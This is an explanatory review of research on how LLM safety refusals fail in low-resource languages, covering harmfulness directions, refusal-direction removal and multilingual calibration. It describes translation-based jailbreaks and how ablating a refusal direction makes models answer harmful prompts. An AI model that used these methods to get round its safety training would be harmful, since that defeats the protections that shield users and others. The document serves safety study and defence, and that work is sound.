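In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models, comparing two ways of dividing the same request between English and either Chinese or Spanish. For GPT-5.4-mini, the choice changed the refusal rate by less than 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek showed differences of up to about 5 points, none statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mistral Small 4 showed a clear difference of 13.7 points in Spanish.

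These figures compare one mixture with another, so they don't show whether mixed requests are riskier than English ones. Chinese and Spanish are both high-resource languages. Automated checks also removed many requests. Zhou and colleagues sampled 20 requests about chemical or biological harm, but only three reached the final analysis.

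## Why does safety learned in English carry over only in part?

A model's pretraining covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called the resulting failures "mismatched generalisation" in *Jailbroken* and listed translation into other languages as one case among many.

Wei and colleagues contrast mismatched generalisation with competing objectives, where a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Translating a plain harmful request into Zulu doesn't create that conflict, so mismatched generalisation explains the result better. It also gives a reason to doubt that larger models will fix the problem on their own. A larger model learns more from its pretraining text, so it can gain more abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

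But mismatched generalisation doesn't predict how much protection a model will lose. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only about 13% of harmful Bengali prompts. It should have answered most of them if refusals worked only in languages with plenty of safety examples, so some of its safety training evidently carried over. Mismatched generalisation also doesn't explain why some later models were least safe in English.

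### Is pretraining the bottleneck?

In *The Language Barrier*, an early study, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to find which stage of training causes this gap. They began by giving GPT-4 machine-translated harmful prompts. In nine high-resource languages, nearly every answer was relevant, and at most 2% of the relevant answers were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Maori, between 18% and 35% of answers were irrelevant, and 25% to 38% of the relevant ones were harmful. Across all prompts in the low-resource languages, the average rate of harmful answers works out to about 22%.

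They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model, on safety data they had translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, with the same amount of data for each. The table also includes Meta's own chat version of the model. The harmful rates in the table count only relevant answers.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
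|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Shen and colleagues found that the pretrained model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. A gap between them opened during safety training, even when every language had equal data. Fine-tuning on one low-resource language alone brought little or no improvement, even in that language. They concluded that the bottleneck is probably in pretraining, because a model that has processed very little Hausa can't learn much from safety examples in Hausa.

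Their best evidence for this is the accuracy of the scoring model they trained for RLHF. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. If a scoring model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones in Igbo, for example, its scores can't be used to train another model to refuse in Igbo.

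A more direct test gave the pretraining explanation less support. Shen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on many languages. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. Translation errors are another possible cause. A fairly small translation model produced all the non-English training data, and garbled Hausa examples would teach even a well-pretrained model little.

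The harmful rates also cover only relevant answers, which Meta's chat version gave to just 36.8% of low-resource prompts. As a share of all prompts, harmful answers were more common in high-resource languages (roughly 32%) than in low-resource ones (roughly 21%), which reverses the gap. The study shows that balanced safety data was not enough for Llama 2, whose pretraining text was about 90% English. Models with more multilingual pretraining may fail for a different reason.

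### How to measure a harmfulness direction

When a model answers a harmful request in Burmese, it may not have distinguished the request internally from a harmless one, or it may have distinguished them but still not refused. The answer looks the same either way, so to tell which happened, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If harmful prompts tend to lie on one side of this space and harmless prompts on the other, a line from one group to the other gives a harmfulness direction. The calculation, which builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, has four steps:

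1. Give the model many harmful and harmless prompts, and record the activations *h*(*x*) for the last token of each prompt *x* at one chosen layer. By the last token, the model has processed the whole request.
2. Average the activations of the harmful prompts to get μ<sub>H</sub>, and those of the harmless prompts to get μ<sub>N</sub>.
3. Subtract one average from the other and divide by the length of the result, so that the direction has length 1: *v* = (μ<sub>H</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub>) / ‖μ<sub>H</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub>‖.
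4. Score any new prompt by projecting its activations onto the direction: *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*. A higher score means that the prompt lies further towards the harmful side.

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers. If harmful prompts average (5, 1) and harmless ones (2, −3), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (4, 2) scores 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. The harmful average scores 3.8 and the harmless average −1.2, so the new prompt looks harmful.

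Researchers can judge the scores by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about harm, but that information might not affect the model's answer.

To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They can remove the direction, which sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. They can also add a multiple of the direction to raise the score by a chosen amount. If the model then refuses a request it would otherwise have answered, the higher score was enough to cause the refusal.

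The direction reflects every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including those unrelated to harm. If all the harmful prompts mention weapons and all the harmless ones are about cooking, the direction may partly separate weapons from cooking.

### High scores, few refusals

Aziz and colleagues applied this method to three open models in 23 languages, using machine-translated prompts. The models' refusals of harmful prompts fell sharply in low-resource languages:

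| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful prompts | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmful prompts | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Average, harmful prompts | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Average, harmless prompts | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

The true figures may be slightly lower, because the automated grader wrongly counted answers as refusals more often than it missed refusals. In a check of 600 low-resource answers, it agreed with people on 92.5%.

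Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined. Removing it at the most effective layer cut refusals in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so refusal depended on it. They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other 13 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and far above chance in all of them, including some where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful prompts.

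Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, however. Most still scored above harmless prompts, but fewer reached the range where the models usually refused. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones.

A model can separate harmful from harmless prompts well and still refuse few of the harmful ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 2. Scores for harmful and harmless prompts each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, so about two-thirds of each group's scores lie within 1 point of that group's average.

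| Prompts | Average score | Refused, threshold 2 | Refused, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 4 | 98% | over 99% |
| English, harmless | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| Low-resource, harmful | 1.5 | 31% | 93% |
| Low-resource, harmless | −1.5 | under 1% | 7% |

In the low-resource language, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are 3 points apart and the AUC is 0.98, yet the model refuses only 31% of harmful prompts because the threshold, which suits English, is too high for this language. If the threshold were lowered to 0, the model would refuse 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones in this language. Adding 2 to every low-resource score would have the same effect. But a threshold of 0 would also make the model refuse half of the harmless English prompts, so the correction has to depend on the language.

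Real models don't apply a single cut-off like this. Aziz and colleagues tested a remedy that adds the direction when a small classifier labels a prompt harmful, then examined the harmful prompts that the models still didn't refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these prompts harmless. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of them harmful and the remedy had added the direction, but the model still answered. Llama's failures were about evenly divided between the two kinds. Qwen did worst in Amharic, where the classifier caught 84% of harmful prompts, but even with the remedy the model didn't refuse more than half of all harmful prompts. A low score explains many of the missing refusals, but something else must also be preventing refusal in Qwen.

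### Do the studies of model activations conflict?

In an earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attributed more of the problem to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They compiled the 14-language prompt set that Aziz and colleagues later extended. They computed directions in much the same way, but called them refusal directions and first dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse.

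Removing the English refusal direction made several models answer harmful prompts in every language tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and all were roughly parallel. The models evidently used much the same internal mechanism to refuse in all of these languages. Yoruba was a partial exception. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced the share of harmful prompts it answered from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most other languages.

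Wang and colleagues attributed the failures to poor separation between the two groups of prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. English had the highest score in all three models they measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. But Llama answered 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so poor separation by this measure can't be the main reason it failed in Yoruba.

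A low silhouette score is also compatible with a high AUC, because the silhouette score uses all the dimensions of the activations, and two groups can overlap in most of them while separating well along one. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful prompts that got answers lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. The lower scores that Aziz and colleagues measured would produce the same pattern. The two studies therefore disagree more in their explanations than in their results.

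Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Language of the prompts | No change | English direction removed | English direction added |
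|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | nearly 100% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The English direction affected all three languages, but adding it restored only part of the missing protection in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from those two languages were much weaker. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed the model's answers in English, while removing the Belarusian direction made it answer 93% of harmful English prompts. Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. The second claim is slightly too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful Belarusian prompts answered from 25% to 72%.

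The results also depended on the layer. The Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova ran the main comparison, but resembled it most at around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction matched best at around layers 20 to 25. A study that checks a single layer could therefore miss a signal that the model encodes elsewhere. These results come from one model. Ivanova checked the machine translations with a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native proficiency in any of the three languages.

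*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* gives a much bleaker picture. It tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using a new dataset called LoDNA. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also rewrote them to suit local culture. The study measures how much of the English refusal signal remains in another language:

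retained share = (*r*<sub>EN</sub> · *r*<sub>L</sub>) / (*r*<sub>EN</sub> · *r*<sub>EN</sub>) × 100%

Here *r*<sub>EN</sub> is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, before scaling to length 1, and *r*<sub>L</sub> is the same difference in the other language. The formula divides the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in the other language, measured along the English direction, by the same gap in English. In the invented example, the gap is 3 in the other language and 4 in English, so the retained share is 75%.

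Of the 12 model-language pairs with published figures, 11 retained less than 10% when the prompts were direct translations. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture made little difference. Within each language, the directions from translated and rewritten prompts were almost identical, so unfamiliar cultural references probably weren't the main cause.

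A retained share of 10% is hard to reconcile with an AUC above 0.85. In the invented example, it would shrink the gap in the low-resource language from 3 points to 0.4. With the same spread of scores, the AUC would drop from 0.98 to 0.61, and no threshold would work well. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the model would refuse 58% of harmful prompts and 42% of harmless ones. The AUC could stay high only if the scores were also much less spread out.

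Six of the 12 retained shares were below zero, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Two of the six were for Qwen2.5, at about −1% each in Swahili and Amharic. Aziz and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model of similar size in the same two languages and found AUCs well above chance. Spread can't easily explain that difference, so the studies seem to conflict here.

The layer probably isn't the reason either, at least for Qwen, because one study used layer 16 and the other layer 15. But the studies used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the activations. The LoDNA researchers did not add or remove any direction, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Running both measures on the same model and prompts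 would show which of these differences matters.

The two studies do agree that Llama did better in Swahili than in Amharic. Its retained share was 27% in Swahili and −7% in Amharic, and in the tests by Aziz and colleagues it refused 39% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 10% in Amharic.

A high AUC may not show that a method detects harm. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that had little in common with the harmful ones, so a method could separate the two sets by topic or vocabulary alone. A later study, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), replaced the ordinary instructions with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about killing a process. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average AUC dropped by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource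 ones. Aya Expanse 8B showed a similar pattern.

A drop of 0.276 would take an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.62. Translation could explain some of the drop, because prompts that depend on double meanings are hard to translate. But such a large drop suggests that the earlier AUCs overstated how well the models' activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages.

In the threshold example, suppose some harmless prompts in the low-resource language resemble harmful ones and average a score of 1 instead of −1.5. The AUC between these and the harmful prompts would be only 0.64. With a threshold of 0, the model would still refuse 93% of harmful prompts, but it would also refuse 84% of the harmless look-alikes.

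| Study | Models | Low-resource languages | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Yoruba | Effect of changing the direction; separation of the two groups | Directions transfer, but separation is best in English |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5 14B | Bashkir, Tajik, Belarusian | Effect of changing the direction | Transfer is weaker where the model rarely refuses |
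| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | AUC with ordinary harmless prompts | Mostly above 0.85, with lower scores for harmful prompts |
| *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | Versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Retained share of the English signal | Under 10% in 11 of 12 pairings |
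| *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* | Qwen2.5 7B, Aya Expanse 8B | Low-resource tier | Drop in AUC with look-alike harmless prompts | 0.276, against 0.003 in English |

Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. In many low-resource languages, the activations of the models studied contain enough information to tell an openly harmful request from an everyday one, but the models often fail to refuse. The information needed for finer distinctions seems to be weak. All of these models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may work differently.

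### Why did toxicity training transfer better?

One kind of safety training has carried over from English very well. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to avoid toxic text, such as insults and obscenities, using 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that doesn't need a separate scoring model.

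They then gave the models the openings of texts likely to turn toxic, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because the training adjusted under 2% of their parameters, to save computing power. The text also became somewhat less fluent by an automated measure.

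To find out why English training also reduced toxicity in other languages, researchers searched mGPT's 196,608 neurons and found 36 that promote toxic text. A neuron here is a small unit that responds to a pattern in the activations and makes certain words more likely. Some of the 36 made related words more likely in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. Turning down all 36 by hand cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. English training had reduced the activity of the same neurons, which explains how it could also reduce toxicity in Spanish or Russian.

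Refusal may also rely on parts of a model that languages share. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports pathways that carry safety information in both high-resource and other languages, and the parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found suggest the same. So the existence of shared parts can't explain why toxicity training seems to transfer better.

One possible reason is that refusing harmful requests is a different kind of task from becoming less toxic. To become less toxic, a model only has to make certain words and themes less likely, which it can do gradually. To refuse, it has to connect the meaning of a whole request to a different type of answer. Halving the activity of a toxic neuron still makes the text less toxic, but if a harmful request produces a signal half as strong in Hausa as in English, the model may not refuse at all. A toxicity score also improves if the model becomes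 bland everywhere, whereas a model that refused everything would be useless. This explanation fits the threshold example, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

The choice of languages probably matters at least as much. The toxicity scorer supported no low-resource languages, so all 17 were high- or medium-resource. Refusal also carries over fairly well to such languages. The models tested by Aziz and colleagues refused 78.9% of harmful prompts in medium-resource languages, only 9 percentage points less than in high-resource ones, but their refusal rate fell steeply in low-resource languages. Toxicity training might also be less effective in those languages.

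mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text of the languages tested. It improved more in languages where it represented a sentence and its English translation in similar ways. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by using the model's activations to match sentences with their translations, and found a correlation of 0.73 with the improvement. About half of the variation in improvement between languages is therefore associated with this similarity.

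Training in more than one language may also help refusals carry over. *Safety Kernel* (2026) cites the study *Multilingual Refusal Alignment*, which found that refusals transferred more broadly after training in several languages than after training in English alone.

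## Do models show uncertainty when they fail in these languages?

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, something might still give the failure away. The answer might contain a hedge, or the model might refuse the same request on a second try. At least five signals could serve as a warning:

| Signal | What it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A hedge such as "probably", or a percentage the model gives on request | Any user |
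| Probability | How likely the model's own calculations make the answer it picks | The developer, or anyone running an open model |
| Variation | How much the answers differ when the same prompt is repeated | Anyone willing to send the prompt several times |
| Guard-model confidence | The score attached to a "safe" or "unsafe" label | Whoever runs the guard model |
| Activations | A probe's reading of whether the prompt looks harmful | Anyone with access to the model's internals |

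Most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, on which models' confidence is usually less reliable outside English. Only one of the studies described here measured how uncertain chatbots were about harmful requests in several languages. It found more variation in low-resource languages, which at first seems to contradict the idea that models fail there without warning.

### How researchers measure calibration

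A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. Each bin *b* counts in proportion to the number of answers in it, *n*<sub>b</sub>:

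ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 57 of them (95%) right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It gives the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 20 of them (50%) right, a gap of 20 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

A low ECE does not make confidence useful for catching errors. A model that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also report an AUC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence the same, although only overconfidence hides failures.

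Measuring calibration across pooled languages can completely hide a failure in one of them. Suppose a guard model labels 950 English requests and 50 Yoruba ones, all with 95% confidence, and gets 931 of the English labels and 19 of the Yoruba labels right. Its overall accuracy is also 95%, so its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Calculated separately, the ECE is 3 percentage points in English and 57 in Yoruba.

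### Confidence on exam questions

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison across languages in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They tested open models from eight families on human-translated multiple-choice questions, covering general knowledge in 15 languages and reading comprehension in 122. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. The table shows general-knowledge results for Meta's Llama 3 and for Aya, a model built for many languages.

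| Language | Llama 3: correct | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 3: AUC | Aya: correct | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6 | 0.80 | 57.4% | 20.7 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 28.3 | 0.62 | 42.3% | 30.2 | 0.70 |
| Bengali | 35.2% | 24.9 | 0.58 | 31.3% | 29.0 | 0.60 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 23.8 | 0.61 | 31.3% | 32.0 | 0.58 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2 | 0.58 | 26.4% | 30.1 | 0.61 |

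With four options, guessing gets 25% right, so both models did little better than chance in Yoruba. Llama 3's average confidence there must be within 8.2 points of its accuracy, so it was also low, and anyone who checked the scores would see that the model was struggling. Aya was overconfident in every language, so its average confidence in Yoruba was probably around 56%, about twice its accuracy. Two models can therefore fail at nearly the same rate in the same language but differ greatly in how clearly their confidence scores show it.

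Llama 3's expected calibration error averaged 23.1 points across the 14 languages other than English. Overall, its confidence in these languages was lower than its accuracy, which is the opposite of failing without warning. But its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less reliably than in English. AUC, which measures this ability, was lower outside English in all eight model families, by 0.06 to 0.16.

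More multilingual pretraining seems to improve calibration. Qwen2.5, whose pretraining text covers 29 languages, had an ECE of 15.8 points in English and 21.2 in the other languages. Qwen3, whose pretraining text covers 119 languages, had an ECE of 12.1 in English and 13.7 in the others. Qwen3 is also newer and differs in other ways, so the extra languages may not explain all of the improvement. Its AUC still dropped from 0.82 in English to 0.73 in the other languages.

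The exact sizes of these gaps call for some caution. For Llama 3 in Chinese, the published ECE is 41.9 points, but the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is only 0.196. An average gap of 41.9 points would account for at least 0.176 of that score. The remaining 0.02 would be possible only if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but the AUC was 0.51, close to chance. The ECE and Brier score almost certainly describe different confidence scores.

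Llama 3 was mostly overconfident when writing out solutions to maths problems in Bengali. It solved 18% of them, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 66 points. Underconfidence can account for at most 18 of those points, because a model can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy. In English it solved 64%, with an ECE of 18 points. For these figures, Zhou and colleagues measured confidence by how far each token's probability exceeded the runner-up's. Across four ways of measuring confidence, the average ECE on maths was 14.7 points in English and 30.1 in other languages. On open factual questions it was 17.6 in English and 35.4 in other languages.

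A model can assign high token probabilities to a fluent but wrong solution, because they measure how predictable the text is to the model, not whether it is correct. The same would apply to a fluent harmful answer.

### A better signal in earlier layers

Some of the missing uncertainty may be present inside the model but lost before the output. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's final prediction step to its earlier layers to measure how much probability each layer gave to the answer the model eventually chose. Calibration improved through the last layer in English, but in most other languages it peaked somewhat earlier, at about layer 24 or later in the 32-layer models, and then got worse.

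They suspect that English-centred training adapts a model's last layers to English output and makes them work less well for other languages. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it, because they did not train otherwise identical models on different mixes of languages.

Averaging the better layers for each language reduced Llama 3's mean expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions from 22.4 to 6.0 points and raised its AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. Aya's ECE fell from 24.4 to 11.4 points but its AUC did not change, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely but was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

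The method works only if the language of a question is known, and choosing the layers requires a small set of marked questions in that language. A language that the developer has overlooked gets no correction, and a sentence that mixes Hindi and English has no single setting. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that chooses a layer without information about the language. On maths problems, its average ECE was 19.3 points, almost as good as the 19.1 for the language-specific version. On factual questions, it was 23.5, compared with 20.8 for the language-specific version and 24.4 with no correction.

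### Fine-tuning can add confidence without accuracy

Pretrained models are often better calibrated than the chatbots made from them. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on general instruction data, mostly unrelated to the languages they tested. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions in 29 languages from one benchmark and 42 from another. The table gives averages over the 42 languages.

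| Model | Version | Correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Pretrained | 32.6% | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuned | 37.2% | 31.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuned with label smoothing | 37.0% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained | 43.1% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 43.9% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned with label smoothing | 43.8% | 3.2 |

The problem is clearest in Yoruba, which was not in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models were more confident in Yoruba but no more accurate. However, fine-tuning slightly reduced the calibration error of the third model, Mistral 7B, on the 29-language benchmark, from 15.0 to 13.2 points.

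Label smoothing changes the target probabilities a model is trained to match. Normally the correct answer has a target of 1 and every other answer has 0. With a smoothing rate of 0.1 and four possible answers, the correct one has a target of 0.925 and the others 0.025 each, so training no longer rewards near-certainty. Huang and colleagues found that this also reduced overconfidence in languages missing from the fine-tuning data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

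The result matters for refusals because developers use the same kind of fine-tuning to teach models to refuse. English safety examples might make a model more confident in Yoruba about whether to answer, without improving its decisions. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

Their models became overconfident, while Llama 3 in Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice tests was mostly underconfident outside English. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident evidently depends on the model, its fine-tuning and the kind of question. Both studies indicate that a confidence score can mean something different in another language, so a cut-off chosen in English may catch far fewer errors in other languages.

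### Hedges and stated percentages

Ordinary users can't see a model's probabilities, only what it writes. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared the two in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They gave 23 open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For each question, they recorded the probability of the chosen option, how often the model chose the same option in ten attempts, the confidence it stated as a percentage, and a verbal hedge.

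The probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement between the ten attempts, hedges, and stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25% confidence on questions with only four options. Asking for a hedge also made the probabilities less well calibrated. Their ECE was 11 points when the model only had to answer and 28 points when it also had to add a hedge in the style of some examples.

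Calibration was better in English than in every other language tested except French, where the difference could be due to chance. Lower accuracy explained part of the gap, but calibration still differed by language after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They describe all seven languages as high-resource, though Hindi is in the middle tier by its share of Common Crawl. The study therefore can't show how poor calibration is in low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

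When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let five of the models write freely, the models' hedges were slightly better calibrated than their token probabilities, but neither was a reliable guide to accuracy. The expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 49 points for hedges and 54 for probabilities. The AUC was about 0.56 for both, where 0.5 is chance, so trusting the more confident answers would have been little better than choosing at random.

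Readers also need to interpret a hedge the same way as the people measuring it. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to judge, from wording alone, how confident an AI model seemed in its answer. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more confident, and Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less confident. A hedge that would make an English reader check an answer might not have that effect in Hindi.

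### Models that don't say "I don't know"

A model could also show uncertainty by abstaining, which means declining to answer a question when it is likely to be wrong. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) published an early study of abstention across languages, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They tested seven low-resource South Asian languages, including Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, and scored a decision as correct if the model abstained when its answer would have been wrong or answered when it would have been right.

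In one method, the model stated its confidence as a number and abstained when the number was low. With Aya-13B, 61% of decisions were correct in high-resource languages but only 49% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so its stated confidence gave no warning when it failed.

With the same method, GPT-4 scored slightly higher in low-resource languages on general-knowledge questions (49% against 43%) but lower on commonsense questions (38% against 54%). These scores are hard to compare between languages because they depend on how often the model is right. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly would score 70% by always abstaining.

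Feng and colleagues had more success when the model commented on its own answer in three related languages and then decided whether to keep it. On general knowledge questions, GPT-4 decided correctly 68% of the time in the low-resource languages and 79% in the high-resource ones. The approach was better than the alternatives on average, but it takes several extra model calls per question.

Models may hedge so poorly partly because they learn hedges as habits of language. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese alone, with no fine-tuning. Its average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model) was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions, compared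 with 8.3% for familiar ones.

This is probably because the model copied a convention from classical texts, in which officials politely profess ignorance before giving a detailed answer. Chen and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. They also found no useful hedging in small English and Japanese models. If fine-tuning teaches a model to express doubt mainly in English, its hedging in other languages may still follow conventions it learned in pretraining.

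### Why exam questions may not predict refusals

These studies test whether a model is confident in a fact, but refusal depends on whether the model judges that it should answer at all. Suppose someone asks in Swahili for help with bank fraud, and the model correctly describes how banks check identities. Its high confidence is justified because the description is accurate, but it still failed by answering, and its confidence in the facts doesn't reveal that failure.

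Perfect calibration on facts would therefore not signal that an answer is harmful. It could even increase the harm, because a correct, confident answer to a dangerous request is more useful to a criminal than a hesitant wrong one. Poor calibration in Swahili might discourage someone from using a harmful answer, but for reasons unrelated to safety.

The relevant measure would be the model's confidence in its decision to answer, which chatbots don't normally report. For stated confidence and probability, the claim that models fail without warning is therefore well supported for some models on factual questions and contradicted for others, but it is only inferred for harmful requests.

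### Variation in answers to harmful requests

Researchers can estimate how settled a model's decision is by sending the same harmful request many times. Zhang and colleagues used their ten answers per prompt to measure how much the safe and unsafe verdicts varied. If *p* is the share of answers that are safe, the response entropy in bits is:

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

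| Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

Average entropy was highest in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili and lowest in English. The low-resource languages also had more prompts that got both safe and unsafe answers. The models' answers were therefore less consistent in these languages, and a developer could have noticed this by repeating the prompts.

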